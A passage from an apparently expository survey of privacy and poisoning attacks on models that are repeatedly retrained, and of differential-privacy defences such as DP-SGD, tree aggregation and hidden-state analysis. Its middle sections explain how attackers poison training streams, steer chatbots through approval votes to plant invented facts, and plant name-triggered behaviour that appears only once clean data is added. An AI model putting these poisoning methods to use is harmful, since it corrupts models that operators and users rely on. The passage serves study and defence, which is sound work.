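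The attacker contributes negative emails and labels them all as spam. Suppose the pool holds 900 emails from the other companies and 100 from the attacker. For simplicity, assume that the filter treats all negative emails alike and that 40% of the other companies' negative emails are spam. If 30% of the 900 emails are negative, the pool has 370 negative emails including the attacker's, and 208 of them (56%) are labeled spam, so the filter learns to call negative emails spam. If 70% of the 900 are negative, 352 of the pool's 730 negative emails (48%) are labeled spam, so the filter learns to let them through. The attacker can tell which case is true by sending the filter a negative email and seeing whether it is marked as spam.

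In general, if the attacker supplies a share p of the data and a share t of the rest has the trait, a record with that trait gets the attacker's label with probability

(p + t(1 − p)q) / (p + t(1 − p)),

where q is the probability without the attack. The attack works on records for which this crosses one half between the two values of t that the attacker wants to distinguish, so it needs records whose label was uncertain to begin with.

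Chase and colleagues tested the attack on census records and on emails from the energy company Enron. An attacker who contributed 9–10% of the training data could tell two candidate proportions apart, such as 30% and 70%, more than 90% of the time, using only the labels the model returned. The attack worked even for a random attribute that had nothing to do with the model's task. An earlier attack that read the model's parameters but contributed no data was barely better than guessing on such attributes.

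Differential privacy gives no guarantee here, because the secret is a property of the whole dataset and would be almost the same without any one record. As in the other experiments, the attacker contributes data once and then probes the model.

### An attacker who responds to every step

In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) let the attacker respond to the model during training. To test how closely real attacks approach the limit set by differential privacy, they trained models with DP-SGD and gave the attacker more and more power.

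In the adaptive version, the attacker first designs a query input, which never goes into the training data. Before each training step, the attacker sees the current parameters and designs a new sample meant to change the model's loss on the query input. The trainer secretly decides at the start whether to use all of these samples or none. At the end, the attacker looks at the loss on the query input across all the intermediate models and guesses which option the trainer chose.

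The result is a measured ε, the smallest value that is consistent with the attacker's success. Solving the two inequalities from the first section for ε gives

ε ≥ log((TPR − δ) / FPR) and ε ≥ log((1 − δ − FPR) / (1 − TPR)),

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. The measured ε is the larger of the two, with a margin for chance because Nasr and colleagues repeated most attacks only 1,000 times.

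Adapting helped the attacker on a dataset of shopping records. With a guarantee of ε = 2, the adaptive attacker reached a measured ε of 0.37, while an attacker who saw every intermediate model but had to choose one sample in advance reached 0.25. Both results were far below the limit, since the corresponding values of e^ε are 1.45 and 1.28, and the guarantee allows 7.4.

An attacker who saw every intermediate model but couldn't adapt its data in response did only slightly better than one who saw just the final model. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the attacker needed to change the data at each step to exploit the extra access. This is the most direct evidence that alternating between contributing and observing reveals more to an attacker than observing alone. But the attacker had the parameters before every training step, whereas a customer of a real service gets answers from a new snapshot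 after thousands of steps. The attacker was also trying to infer whether the trainer had used the attacker's own samples, so the experiment doesn't show how much adapting would help to expose someone else's.

### Recognising one's own submissions

Attackers can recognise their own submissions much more easily than a stranger's sample, partly because they know when they submitted them and can make them as unusual as they like. Nasr and colleagues found that, in neural networks, a sample designed to be unusual gave a higher measured ε than a random one on all three of their datasets. On MNIST, the attack on a random image was hardly better than chance.

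An attacker can also create a comparison group by writing 400 canaries in the same way, submitting a random half for training and keeping the other half. Any systematic difference between the model's scores on the two halves must then come from training.

The attacker can also combine weak evidence from many canaries. Suppose training on a canary shifts its score by half a standard deviation. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a test on one canary would detect the training about 3% of the time. If the scores are independent, the difference between the averages of 200 submitted and 200 withheld canaries has a standard error of √(2/200), or 0.1 standard deviations. The same shift is then five standard errors, and the test detects the training more than 99% of the time.

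This test shows that the operator trained on the batch, but if only some of the canaries were used, it doesn't show which ones. Still, knowing that a kind of submission gets into the training data is useful to an attacker who wants to steer the model.

### Steering a model over many updates

Huang and colleagues describe a network-traffic detector whose training data an attacker can manipulate to hide a later attack. The detector learns which combinations of traffic volumes across a network's links account for most of the normal variation, and flags whatever doesn't fit. An attacker who plans to flood one route first adds junk traffic along it. This makes the route's volume vary more, so the detector comes to treat large swings there as normal.

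An attacker who knew only the traffic on one network link spent a week adding junk there. This raised average traffic by 10% and increased the share of floods that the detector missed from about 4% to 28%. Huang and colleagues also tested attacks lasting many weeks, in which the attacker increased the junk by between 1% and 15% a week. At 15%, the junk quadruples in ten weeks and the detector deteriorates quickly. Growth of 1% a week adds about a tenth over the same period and takes far longer to have an effect, but is harder to notice.

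The operator removed flagged traffic before each retraining, so each week's detector determined which traffic the next one was trained on. An attacker who found out which traffic was flagged would know that the rest had gone into training. But the attacker in these experiments fixed the weekly growth rate in advance and didn't use such information.

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) studies which moments in a stream of data matter most. The model takes one training step on each sample as it arrives, and the attacker may alter a limited number of samples. In the semi-online setting, the attacker cares only about the final model, while in the fully online setting, the model is in use throughout the stream and the attacker wants to do damage the whole time.

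The best time to alter training samples depends on how the model's step size changes. When the step size stayed constant or shrank slowly, attacks on the final model altered samples near the end of the stream, because later training would have diluted earlier changes. Attacks on the whole period tended to start early. When the step size shrank quickly, both kinds of attack altered samples at the start, since later ones hardly changed the model. So a submission can have no visible effect just because it came at the wrong time.

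The final model was easier to attack than the whole series of models. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest that the final model depends heavily on a small number of samples. They recommend using an average of recent models instead, but didn't test this.

*Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) compares two attackers who change the labels in each batch to pull the model towards a target of their choice. The clairvoyant attacker knows the entire data stream in advance, while the greedy one knows only the current model and past data, and looks just one training step ahead. In simulations with simple models, the greedy attacker did nearly as well as the clairvoyant one. The greedy attack worked better when data arrived in small batches, because the attacker could fit the change to the few samples in each. Knowing future data therefore seems to matter much less than knowing the current model accurately.

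Greedy attacks usually cause a gradual decline, which an operator who monitors accuracy can stop. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, designed an attack that leaves accuracy almost unchanged until a single update ruins the model. To a first approximation, a training step on a batch changes the loss on other data by

−β · (g_other · g_batch),

where β is the step size and the g's are the gradients of the loss on the other data and on the batch. Normally the two gradients point in similar directions, so the product is positive and the step lowers both losses. The attacker alters one batch after another so that, for one particular later batch, the product becomes strongly negative. Learning from that batch then undoes what the model knows about everything else.

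In one test, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained normally for 20,000 steps and then on altered images for 1,000 more. Its accuracy stayed at 82%, but one step on an unaltered batch then cut it to 28%. Without those 1,000 steps, a single poisoned batch only lowered accuracy from 83% to 72%.

The attacker here calculates each change from the model's current parameters. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) describes this ability to respond to the model's state as the main difference from ordinary poisoning. An attacker could plausibly have this ability in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own devices and receive its latest parameters each round. An ordinary user of an online service has neither the parameters nor control over whole batches.

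### Steering through feedback

Chatbot users can contribute training data without writing any of it. Many services let users approve or reject answers, and some operators later train on those votes. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one user could plant false information this way.

The attacker chooses the prompts and the votes, but the model has to produce the answers. If the model never gave the false answer, the attacker would have nothing to approve, and if it always did, approval would change little. So the attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true and a false statement, and approves the response when the model picks the false one. In one test, the false statement described a "wag", an animal that doesn't exist.

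Hillel and colleagues first measured what such training can do when the attacker can also write the answers. When 200 of 2,000 examples were malicious, a 7-billion-parameter model chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open ones. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. They report that an attacker who could only prompt and vote also planted invented facts, false financial news and insecure programming habits with a few hundred interactions.

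An invented animal such as the wag is also an excellent canary, because nobody else is likely to have submitted facts about it. If a later snapshot describes wags as the attacker did, and the earlier snapshot didn't, the operator almost certainly trained on the attacker's votes. Hillel and colleagues simulated the feedback logs, mixed them with ordinary preference data and trained on the result, but they didn't run this loop on a live service.

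### Who saw the model they were attacking

The experiments differ in what the attacker learns about the real model before choosing the next contribution:

| Experiment | What guides the contributions | Feedback from the real model while contributing |
|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | The target sample | None; one contribution |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | The attacker's own shadow models | None; one contribution |
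| Chase and colleagues | The trait of interest | None; one contribution |
| Huang and colleagues, over many weeks | A fixed growth rate and local traffic | None |
| Wang and Chaudhuri | The whole data stream, known in advance | None needed |
| Hillel and colleagues | Answers in simulated logs | None between updates |
| Nasr and colleagues, adaptive version | The current parameters | At every training step |
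| Pang and colleagues | The current parameters | At every training step |
| *Attacks on Online Learners*, greedy version | The current model and past data | At every training step |

In the last three, the experimenters give the attacker the current model, so it doesn't have to infer the model's state from probes, as a customer would. None of these three attackers is trying to expose someone else's sample, and the experiments that do expose other people's data leave out the feedback from probing to training. It is therefore still unknown how much an attacker would gain by alternating the two to expose someone else's sample, though mislabelled copies work so well in one round that further rounds may add little.

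### Submissions that work only in company

Probing after an update can also mislead attackers about their own submissions. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned data can have no visible effect until someone adds clean data.

In Clarke and colleagues' main experiment, a language model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. When the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the original model on these lists alone, it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 similar lists, written without the German instruction in reply to users with other names or no name, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time when an ordinary question mentioned Michael. It still answered in English for other names.

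The proposed explanation is that the name and the number task always appear together in the poisoned data, so the data doesn't establish which of them goes with German. Training tends to favour the task, so no German appears when someone asks Michael's questions about other subjects. The clean lists contain the same task without the German influence, which leaves only the name to account for the German. Extra training doesn't explain the result, because training for equally long on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, and twenty times as many of them produced at most 4%.

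The effect also occurs with images. Clarke and colleagues trained a small network on 500 digits that they had marked with a white patch and mislabelled as 7. The network then classified 10% of other marked digits as 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch, that share rose to 61%.

Adding unrelated instructions to the training data weakened the poison. In a training set of fixed size, the German answers peaked when about 30% of the lists were poisoned. The attack also required a minimum number of poisoned lists, regardless of the amount of clean data.

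Clarke and colleagues mixed the poisoned and clean data in a single round of fine-tuning, so they didn't test what happens when the clean data arrives in a later update. But if an operator retrains on everything collected so far, both would be in the same training set. An attacker who probed after the first update would conclude that the submission had failed, and an operator who tested the poisoned data alone would conclude that it was harmless.

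## Adding noise and counting privacy loss across updates

An operator can limit what these attackers learn about any one record by adding random noise during training and calculating the differential-privacy guarantee for the whole series of snapshots.

### One noisy training step

DP-SGD changes ordinary gradient training in two places. As Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling*, each step works like this:

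1. Compute the gradient of the loss separately for every sample in the batch.
2. Shrink any gradient longer than a fixed cap, L, to length L, and keep its direction.
3. Add up the gradients, then add bell-curve noise with standard deviation σL to the total for every parameter.
4. Divide by the batch size, multiply by the step size, and subtract the result from the parameters.

With the cap, no sample can change the total by more than L. If L is 1 and three samples have gradients of length 0.5, 0.8 and 20, the third shrinks to 1 and can no longer dominate the step.

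Suppose an attacker knows every other sample in the batch and sees the parameters before and after the step. The attacker can subtract everything except the target's gradient and the noise. The target then shifts the result by at most 1/σ standard deviations, so

true-positive rate ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate) + 1/σ).

At a false-positive rate of 1%, this limits the true-positive rate to 9.2% for σ = 1 and 1.9% for σ = 4. Without noise, the attacker could be certain. In the earlier averaging examples, natural variation among the other records partly hid the target, but DP-SGD doesn't rely on this because the attacker may know those records or have written them.

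Using a sample repeatedly weakens the protection. Over 100 steps, the target's total shift can grow 100-fold, while the total noise grows only tenfold. For σ = 4, this raises the limit from 1.9% to 57%.

Operators can use less noise if they draw each batch at random and keep the selection secret, because the target is then usually absent from a given step. Under an approximation from Kairouz and colleagues, a batch of 100 drawn from 10,000 records needs only about a hundredth of the noise for the same guarantee per step, while one drawn from an update set of 1,000 needs about a tenth. The same guarantee therefore requires more noise when the update set is small, which is also when the attacks usually work best.

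The standard analysis of DP-SGD assumes that the attacker sees the parameters after every step, so releasing intermediate snapshots does not increase the ε the operator has calculated. Keeping the snapshots secret (the hidden-state assumption) might justify a smaller ε.

### Adding up the cost of several updates

Suppose a record goes into two updates with guarantees ε₁ and ε₂. Its presence can make any first snapshot at most e^ε₁ times as probable and, given that snapshot, any second snapshot at most e^ε₂ times as probable. The pair is then at most e^(ε₁+ε₂) times as probable, so the privacy losses add up, a rule known as basic composition. If a record goes into k updates with guarantee ε each, its total privacy loss is at most kε, and the δ's add up too.

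If the second update doesn't use the record, the cancellation behind the isolation property applies, and the record's privacy loss is only ε₁. An operator who fine-tunes on update sets that share no records can therefore release any number of snapshots, and each record's privacy loss comes only from the update that used it.

Full retraining on accumulated data causes much more privacy loss. If an operator retrains every week for a year, a record from the first week goes into 52 updates. In a simple case where each update is one noisy step with σ = 5 and δ is 10⁻⁵, one update has an ε of about 0.98, and basic composition gives a total ε of about 51 for the year.

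That total is too pessimistic, because independent noise partly averages out. Rényi differential privacy, a related way of measuring privacy loss, gives tighter totals. By the formulas in Kairouz and colleagues, one such step costs α/(2σ²) for any chosen order α above 1, k steps cost kα/(2σ²), and the final guarantee is

ε = kα/(2σ²) + log(1/δ)/(α − 1).

With the best choice of α, the total privacy loss over the 52 updates is about 8.0. To bring the year's total back to 0.98, the operator would need about seven times (√52) as much noise in every update.

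Deleting a record doesn't undo the privacy loss from earlier updates that used it. Retraining without the record adds no further loss for it, but an unlearning method that computes the record's gradient to reverse it uses the record again, so that computation also needs noise.

### A tree of partial sums

Adding fresh noise to every release is wasteful when the releases overlap. Cynthia Dwork, Moni Naor, Toniann Pitassi and Guy Rothblum studied this problem in 2010 as differential privacy under continual observation. *Concurrent Composition for Differentially Private Continual Mechanisms* (2024) restates their definition, in which records arrive one at a time and the operator publishes an answer after each. It compares two input streams that differ in one record and applies the ε limit to the whole sequence of answers.

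The basic example is a running count. Suppose a health agency publishes the total number of cases to date every day for 1,024 days. Let s be the standard deviation of the bell-curve noise needed to hide one patient in a single total. Someone who falls ill on the first day affects all 1,024 totals, so separate noise on each total needs a standard deviation of √1,024 × s = 32s. The agency could instead add noise of size s to each day's new cases and sum the noisy numbers. Each patient then affects only one day's number, but the noise accumulates in the sum, and its standard deviation also reaches 32s by the last day.

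The tree method adds noise to sums over blocks of days. For eight days, the agency computes a noisy sum for each day, each pair of days (1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8), each half (1–4 and 5–8) and all eight days. To publish the total up to day 7, it adds the noisy sums for days 1–4, days 5–6 and day 7.

With 1,024 days, each patient falls into 11 blocks, so each block needs noise of √11 · s. Any running total uses at most ten blocks, so its noise is at most √110 · s, or about 10.5 · s. For about a million days, the noise would be at most about 20 · s, compared with 1,024 · s for either of the simpler methods.

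Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen (2026) prove in *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting* that, for fixed ε and a small enough fixed δ, the expected worst error over n counts must grow at least as fast as (log n)^1.5. The tree method matches that rate, so other methods can reduce the error only by a constant factor. The proof applies even if the agency has all the data in advance, so the difficulty comes from publishing all the running totals rather than from publishing them in real time.

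### Using the tree in training

Kairouz and colleagues use the tree to train models with differentially private follow-the-regularized-leader (DP-FTRL). In its simplest form, the model after t steps is the starting model minus a step size times the sum of all gradients so far. Because that sum is a running total, the trainer can clip the gradients as in DP-SGD and take the noisy total from the tree. Noise added at one step partly cancels earlier noise, whereas DP-SGD adds independent noise at each step, which accumulates.

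DP-FTRL doesn't need random batches, because its guarantee holds for any data order, even one chosen by an attacker. That suits an operator who trains on user data as it comes in, since the newest samples always go into the newest update. In experiments on four datasets, DP-FTRL was more accurate than DP-SGD without random sampling at every privacy level, and more accurate than DP-SGD with random sampling at moderate to large values of ε.

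The accounting is easy to get wrong when data is reused. The first published version of DP-FTRL understated the privacy loss when training passed over the data several times, because a record can then enter the same block more than once. In the eight-day tree, a record used only on day 3 enters four blocks, so its combined effect is at most √4 = 2 caps. If the trainer uses it on days 3 and 4, it enters two single-day blocks once each and three larger blocks twice each, which raises the maximum to √14, about 3.7 caps. Kairouz and colleagues later corrected the theorem and the affected experiments.

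### What a given ε allows

Ignoring δ, the attacker's true-positive rate is at most e^ε times the false-positive rate. If members and non-members are equally common, the attacker's precision, the share of flagged samples that are members, is therefore at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). If one sample in a hundred is a member, the limit is e^ε/(99 + e^ε).

| ε for all releases together | Highest precision, even odds | Highest precision, one member in 100 |
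|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 98% | 36% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |

At ε = 1, an attacker who already has strong suspicions can become much more confident, but one searching a long list learns very little. At ε = 8, the guarantee hardly protects anyone on the list.

The value of δ should be far smaller than one divided by the number of records, because a process that publishes each record in full with probability δ satisfies the definition even at ε = 0.

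### Measured leakage

Jagielski and colleagues tested how close their update attacks come to the limit. They trained a Fashion-MNIST classifier with DP-SGD and updated it on 100 samples. After updates on new data only, the best attack had 59% precision at ε = 0.26 and 63% at ε = 1.1.

The formula's limit is 75% at ε = 1.1 and 56% at ε = 0.26, so the result at ε = 0.26 is slightly above the limit. This may be chance, since there were only 400 trials for each ε. The definition of ε may also explain it. For DP-SGD, ε usually refers to adding or removing a record, but in the membership game another record replaces the target. Kairouz and colleagues note that this can double ε, which would raise the limit from 56% to 63%.

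Solving the precision formula for ε gives ε = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the precision. After allowing for chance, Jagielski and colleagues found that the guaranteed ε was 2.0 to 3.6 times the measured ε in several tests with guarantees between 0.12 and 1.09. Earlier audits of single models had found guarantees five to ten times the measured value, so a small update seems to bring real leakage closer to the guaranteed limit. When the update used all the data, every measured ε was zero, but the researchers caution that this isn't strong evidence that such updates are private.

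Michel and colleagues found a much larger gap. They trained a simple Fashion-MNIST classifier with DP-SGD in five phases, each on a separate part of the data, and released a snapshot after each phase. Because no record appeared in more than one phase, the guarantee for the whole series was the same as for one phase, ε = 8. The canary was a real image, chosen from 1,000 for its unusual gradient. They ran the whole experiment 1,900 times and included the canary in the last phase in about half of the runs.

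The attack using the parameters from before and after the insertion gave a measured ε of 0.49, which corresponds to a precision of at most 62%. Comparing only the losses gave 0.10, and LiRA on the final snapshot gave 0.00, even though the canary had just been inserted. With a guarantee of ε = 1, the parameter attack gave 0.06, and the loss comparison and LiRA both gave zero.

Part of the gap at ε = 8 comes from the limited number of runs. With about 950 runs of each kind and Michel and colleagues' confidence level, even an attack with no errors could have confirmed an ε of only about 4.6. The number of runs doesn't explain the gap at ε = 1, where Jagielski and colleagues had come much closer to the limit with the same images. Their updates had 100 samples, while each phase here used a fifth of the dataset, so update size may explain some of the difference.

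### Label-only outputs, dropout and noise

Fu and colleagues tried three defences against their temporal attack. The first returns only the predicted label. The second, dropout, switches off a random share of the network's units, both during training and when the model answers a query. The third is DP-SGD, with ε added up over all the snapshots. They tested Pythia-70M on film reviews and a small image network on CIFAR-10:

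| Defence | Reviews: timestamp F1 | Reviews: interval F1 | Reviews: test accuracy | CIFAR-10: timestamp F1 | CIFAR-10: interval F1 | CIFAR-10: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 84% | 43% | 78% | 64% | 72% |
| Label only | 88% | 75% | 43% | 76% | 58% | 72% |
| Dropout, 30% | 75% | 73% | 40% | 74% | 56% | 71% |
| Dropout, 50% | 58% | 52% | 41% | 61% | 26% | 72% |
| DP-SGD, total ε = 30 | 36% | 19% | 40% | 40% | 24% | 52% |
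| DP-SGD, total ε = 10 | 17% | 5% | 38% | 26% | 15% | 41% |

Returning only labels doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, but it barely hinders the attack. The review model overfitted so heavily that a correct answer alone was strong evidence of membership. This is consistent with the theorem by Jagielski and colleagues that an earlier snapshot doesn't improve the attack's accuracy when the attacker sees only whether answers are right or wrong. The theorem is about one update, and it doesn't limit what the later snapshot reveals by itself.

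Fu and colleagues conclude that dropout offers the best balance between privacy and accuracy. A dropout rate of 50% cut the interval score on CIFAR-10 by more than half and lowered test accuracy by less than one point. Some of the protection probably comes from weaker memorisation, since accuracy on the review model's training data fell from 99% to 60%. Dropout gives no guarantee against better attacks, though, and an attacker could probably remove some of the randomness by repeating each probe and averaging the results.

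DP-SGD reduced the attack's scores most, but the differences in score are larger than the differences in protection. Always answering "member" can score 67% on timestamps, which is higher than this attack scored against either DP-SGD setting. At ε = 10, the attack on the review model found only 10% of the true membership snapshots, and 63% of the snapshots it flagged were correct.

The formal guarantees in this test are also very weak. At ε = 10, the precision limit is above 99.99%. Fu and colleagues set δ to 0.0005 and the review dataset has 8,544 training sentences, so a process that published about four of them in full would satisfy the definition. The noise defeated this attack, but the guarantee barely limits what a better one could do.

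### What privacy costs a language model

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained entirely with DP-SGD. The model's privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments).

VaultGemma needed batches of about 518,000 sequences in each of 100,000 steps. DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter, and across a billion parameters the noise has a combined length of about 19,000 times the cap on each sequence's gradient. Divided by 518,000 sequences, that is about 4% of the cap. With a batch of 1,000, it would be 19 times the cap, which the average gradient can never exceed. Google Research's *VaultGemma* announcement also lists less stable training and higher computing costs among the drawbacks.

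On standard tests, the result was roughly as good as an ordinary model from five years earlier:

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion, no added noise | GPT-2, 1.5 billion, no added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

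Google found no memorised text when it gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages. The model never reproduced the next 50 tokens, even approximately. Every Gemma model trained without differential privacy reproduced some training text.

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopaedia articles and checked each claim against the real article. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. On AI topics, the figures were 43.2% and 51.9%.

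Their fine-tuning experiment is more relevant to an operator who updates a model. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an older model with six billion parameters, on about 20,000 articles, some of which covered AI products that didn't exist when GPT-J was first trained. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of its claims about the AI topics were correct. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7%, but private fine-tuning at ε = 8 left it at 31.6%, so the model apparently learned nothing about the new topics. On science topics, where GPT-J's original training had covered more of the background, private fine-tuning improved accuracy by about a third as much as ordinary fine-tuning.

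In a smaller experiment, Ramesh and colleagues taught GPT-2 invented facts over 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass for the model to learn it, and at ε = 13 or below, the model didn't learn even the facts that appeared that often. The thresholds would differ with more data, but differential privacy limits how much any model can learn from a few records. Operators often update a model to teach it something recent, and this limit makes that harder when only a few records contain the new fact.

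### Attackers who poison and probe

The guarantee doesn't weaken as an attacker sends more probes. Under the post-processing rule, stated in *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), any calculation on the output of a differentially private process is at least as private as the output itself, provided that the calculation doesn't use the private data again. The guarantee already covers a snapshot's parameters, and any number of answers from the snapshot reveal no more about its training data than the parameters do.

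Poisoning doesn't weaken the differential privacy guarantee, which holds even if the attacker wrote every record except the target. In DP-SGD, the cap on the length of each record's gradient limits how much mislabelled copies can increase the target's influence on the model, and the operator has already chosen the noise to hide a gradient of that length.

An attacker who alternates training and probing chooses new contributions after seeing earlier snapshots, so the dataset isn't fixed in advance. *The Price of Differential Privacy under Continual Observation* (2021) allows for this with an adaptive model, where the attacker picks each record after seeing all previous outputs. In the privacy game for this model, the attacker submits a pair of records at one step of their choice. The operator secretly uses one of them, and the attacker must work out which.

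Composition still works in this game. The attacker sees only the snapshots, so after any given series of them, it submits the same next contribution whichever record the operator used. The contribution therefore reveals nothing new, and the next snapshot can add to the privacy loss only if the operator trains on the secret record again. A privacy proof for a fixed stream doesn't always extend to adaptively chosen data, but Adam Smith and Abhradeep Thakurta showed that the tree method's guarantee does. Training needs a guarantee for adaptively chosen data even without an attacker, because each gradient depends on the current model.

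How much of the permitted leakage an attacker can obtain does change. Michel and colleagues measured leakage of 0.49 under a guarantee of 8, but their attacker couldn't influence training. An attacker who poisons the data may get closer to the limit, so an operator can't treat the gap between the two figures as a safety margin.

### What the guarantee leaves open

Differential privacy's limit on ε applies to a single record, and the limit for a group of m records is m times as high. In VaultGemma's training data, the same document can appear up to seven times, and Google counts each copy of a repeated sequence as a separate record. For text that appears seven times, the guarantee weakens from ε ≤ 2 to ε ≤ 14, though most source datasets contributed a document fewer than three times.

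The same applies to a user who asks a chatbot many questions during an illness. With ε = 1 for each question, the guarantee for 20 questions together is only ε = 20, so it protects the wording of any one question but not the fact that the person was ill. The operator can instead use user-level privacy, which treats everything from one user as a single record. This requires capping each person's combined contribution and usually adding more noise for the same ε.

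The noise also doesn't hide facts about the whole population, so property inference still works. For example, an adversary could still learn that an update consisted mostly of messages about hockey.

The guarantee also does little against an attacker who steers the model with many samples. With m poisoned records, the attacker can make an outcome up to e^(mε) times as probable. For 200 records, that factor is only 7.4 at ε = 0.01, but at ε = 1 it is too large to be a practical limit. An attacker who submits 200 similar canaries may therefore be able to tell that the operator trained on them, even when the noise hides each one individually.

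## Hiding the intermediate versions

The standard ε for DP-SGD covers an attacker who sees the model's parameters after every training step, but most attackers never see the intermediate versions. An operator may take 100,000 steps and release only the final model, so the real protection could be much stronger than the calculated ε guarantees. It is stronger for some simple models, but for neural networks it depends on how often training uses each record and on how the change that record made affects later steps.

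### Why the accounting covers every step

A single step is easy to analyse if the attacker knows the current parameters, and composition then adds up the privacy loss over all the steps. Analysing the final model alone is much harder, because each gradient depends on parameters that earlier gradients and noise have already changed. An ε that covers every version of the model also covers the final one, so the standard ε is safe but may overstate the privacy loss from releasing only the final model.

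Suppose a model has one parameter, σ is 1, and the operator uses the target record only in the first step. The record shifts the parameter by at most one standard deviation of the noise. An attacker who sees the result of that step can identify at most 9.2% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. If 99 more steps follow and the shift doesn't change the other gradients, the accumulated noise is ten times as large, and an attacker who sees only the final model can identify at most 1.3% of members at the same false-positive rate.

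If the operator instead uses the record in all 100 steps, the record's total shift grows faster than the noise and reaches ten standard deviations in the final model. An attacker who sees every step and combines the 100 separate shifts also gets ten standard deviations, so hiding the intermediate models gives no extra privacy here.

### When the loss is convex

A loss function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Linear and logistic regression have convex losses, but neural networks generally don't. If the step size is small enough, a gradient step on a convex loss never moves two models further apart. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere, each step brings them closer together.

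With a squared-distance loss, for example, each step might bring any two models 1% closer. A shift then shrinks to 37% of its original size after 100 steps and to less than 1% after 500. Even if the operator uses a record in every step, its total shift never exceeds 100 times the shift from one step. Old noise shrinks too, and the total noise levels off at about seven times the noise of one step. The privacy loss therefore stops growing at the level that composition reaches after 199 steps.

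Chourasia, Ye and Shokri (2021), in *Differential Privacy Dynamics of Langevin Diffusion and Noisy Gradient Descent*, proved a general version for smooth, strongly convex losses when every step uses all the data. After K steps, the Rényi privacy loss of order α is at most

αS²/(λσ²n²) · (1 − e^(−ληK/2)),

where S is the most that one record can change the sum of the gradients, λ is the minimum curvature, σ sets the noise level, n is the number of records and η is the step size. Composition gives αS²ηK/(4σ²n²), which grows in proportion to K.

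In one of their illustrations, n is 5,000, S is 4, λ is 1, and η and σ are both 0.02. Converted to an ordinary ε with δ = 10⁻⁵, the figure from composition is 0.6 after 1,000 steps, 2.0 after 10,000 and 6.9 after 100,000. The new formula gives 0.27 in all three cases. Composition gives the lower figure only for about the first 160 steps. The operator can use whichever figure is smaller.

Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, showed that privacy loss can stop growing without strong convexity if the parameters stay within a bounded region. If no gradient is longer than L, two training runs that differ in one record but otherwise make the same random choices drift apart by at most about ηL/n per step on average. In a region of width D, they need about Dn/(Lη) steps to reach opposite ends. After that, they can't get any further apart, and more steps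 add no privacy loss.

That point can come after roughly a million steps, as it does with 10,000 records, a region ten units wide, gradients of length 1 and a step size of 0.1. An operator who stops earlier gets no benefit from this result. For strongly convex losses the point comes much sooner, because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of records.

### A loss function that stores the history

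In a neural network, a small early shift can grow instead of fading, because two almost identical models can lie on opposite sides of a ridge in the loss, and further training then moves them apart.

*It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) uses this freedom to construct a non-convex loss for which the final model leaks as much as all the intermediate ones together. The model has one parameter. Its low-order digits hold the result of the latest noisy step, and its high-order digits hold a running total of the evidence that the target record is in the data.

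Suppose each record has a 10% chance of entering a batch, σ is 1, and the parameter is 120.8. The 120 stands for total evidence of 0.12, and the 0.8 comes from the latest step. A value of 0.8 is 1.035 times as likely with the target in the dataset as without it. The logarithm of 1.035 is about 0.034, which rounds up to 0.04, so the next gradients remove the 0.8 and add 40. The new noise changes only the small digits, so the total can still be read. Clipping would normally prevent such a large change, but here a very large number of records each contribute a tiny part of it.

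Annamalai trained this model 10,000 times, including the target in half of the runs, for guarantees between ε = 1 and ε = 10. The leakage measured from the final model matched each guarantee, although the measurements did not account for chance variation.

The example rules out any theorem that gives DP-SGD a smaller ε for every loss function just because the intermediate versions are hidden. It doesn't show that ordinary training stores its history this way. A normal loss function doesn't decode the parameters and add up evidence about one record. Annamalai leaves open whether the losses people use have some property that makes secrecy help.

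Asoodeh and Diaz (2023), in *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge*, proved that the privacy loss levels off without convexity if the trainer keeps the parameters within a bounded region. Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, gave another proof that also requires gradients to change gradually as the parameters change. In their analysis, the privacy loss takes longer to level off than in the convex case and ends up higher. Annamalai's loss function doesn't meet these conditions, because its gradient jumps and its parameter can keep growing.

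### What audits find in real networks

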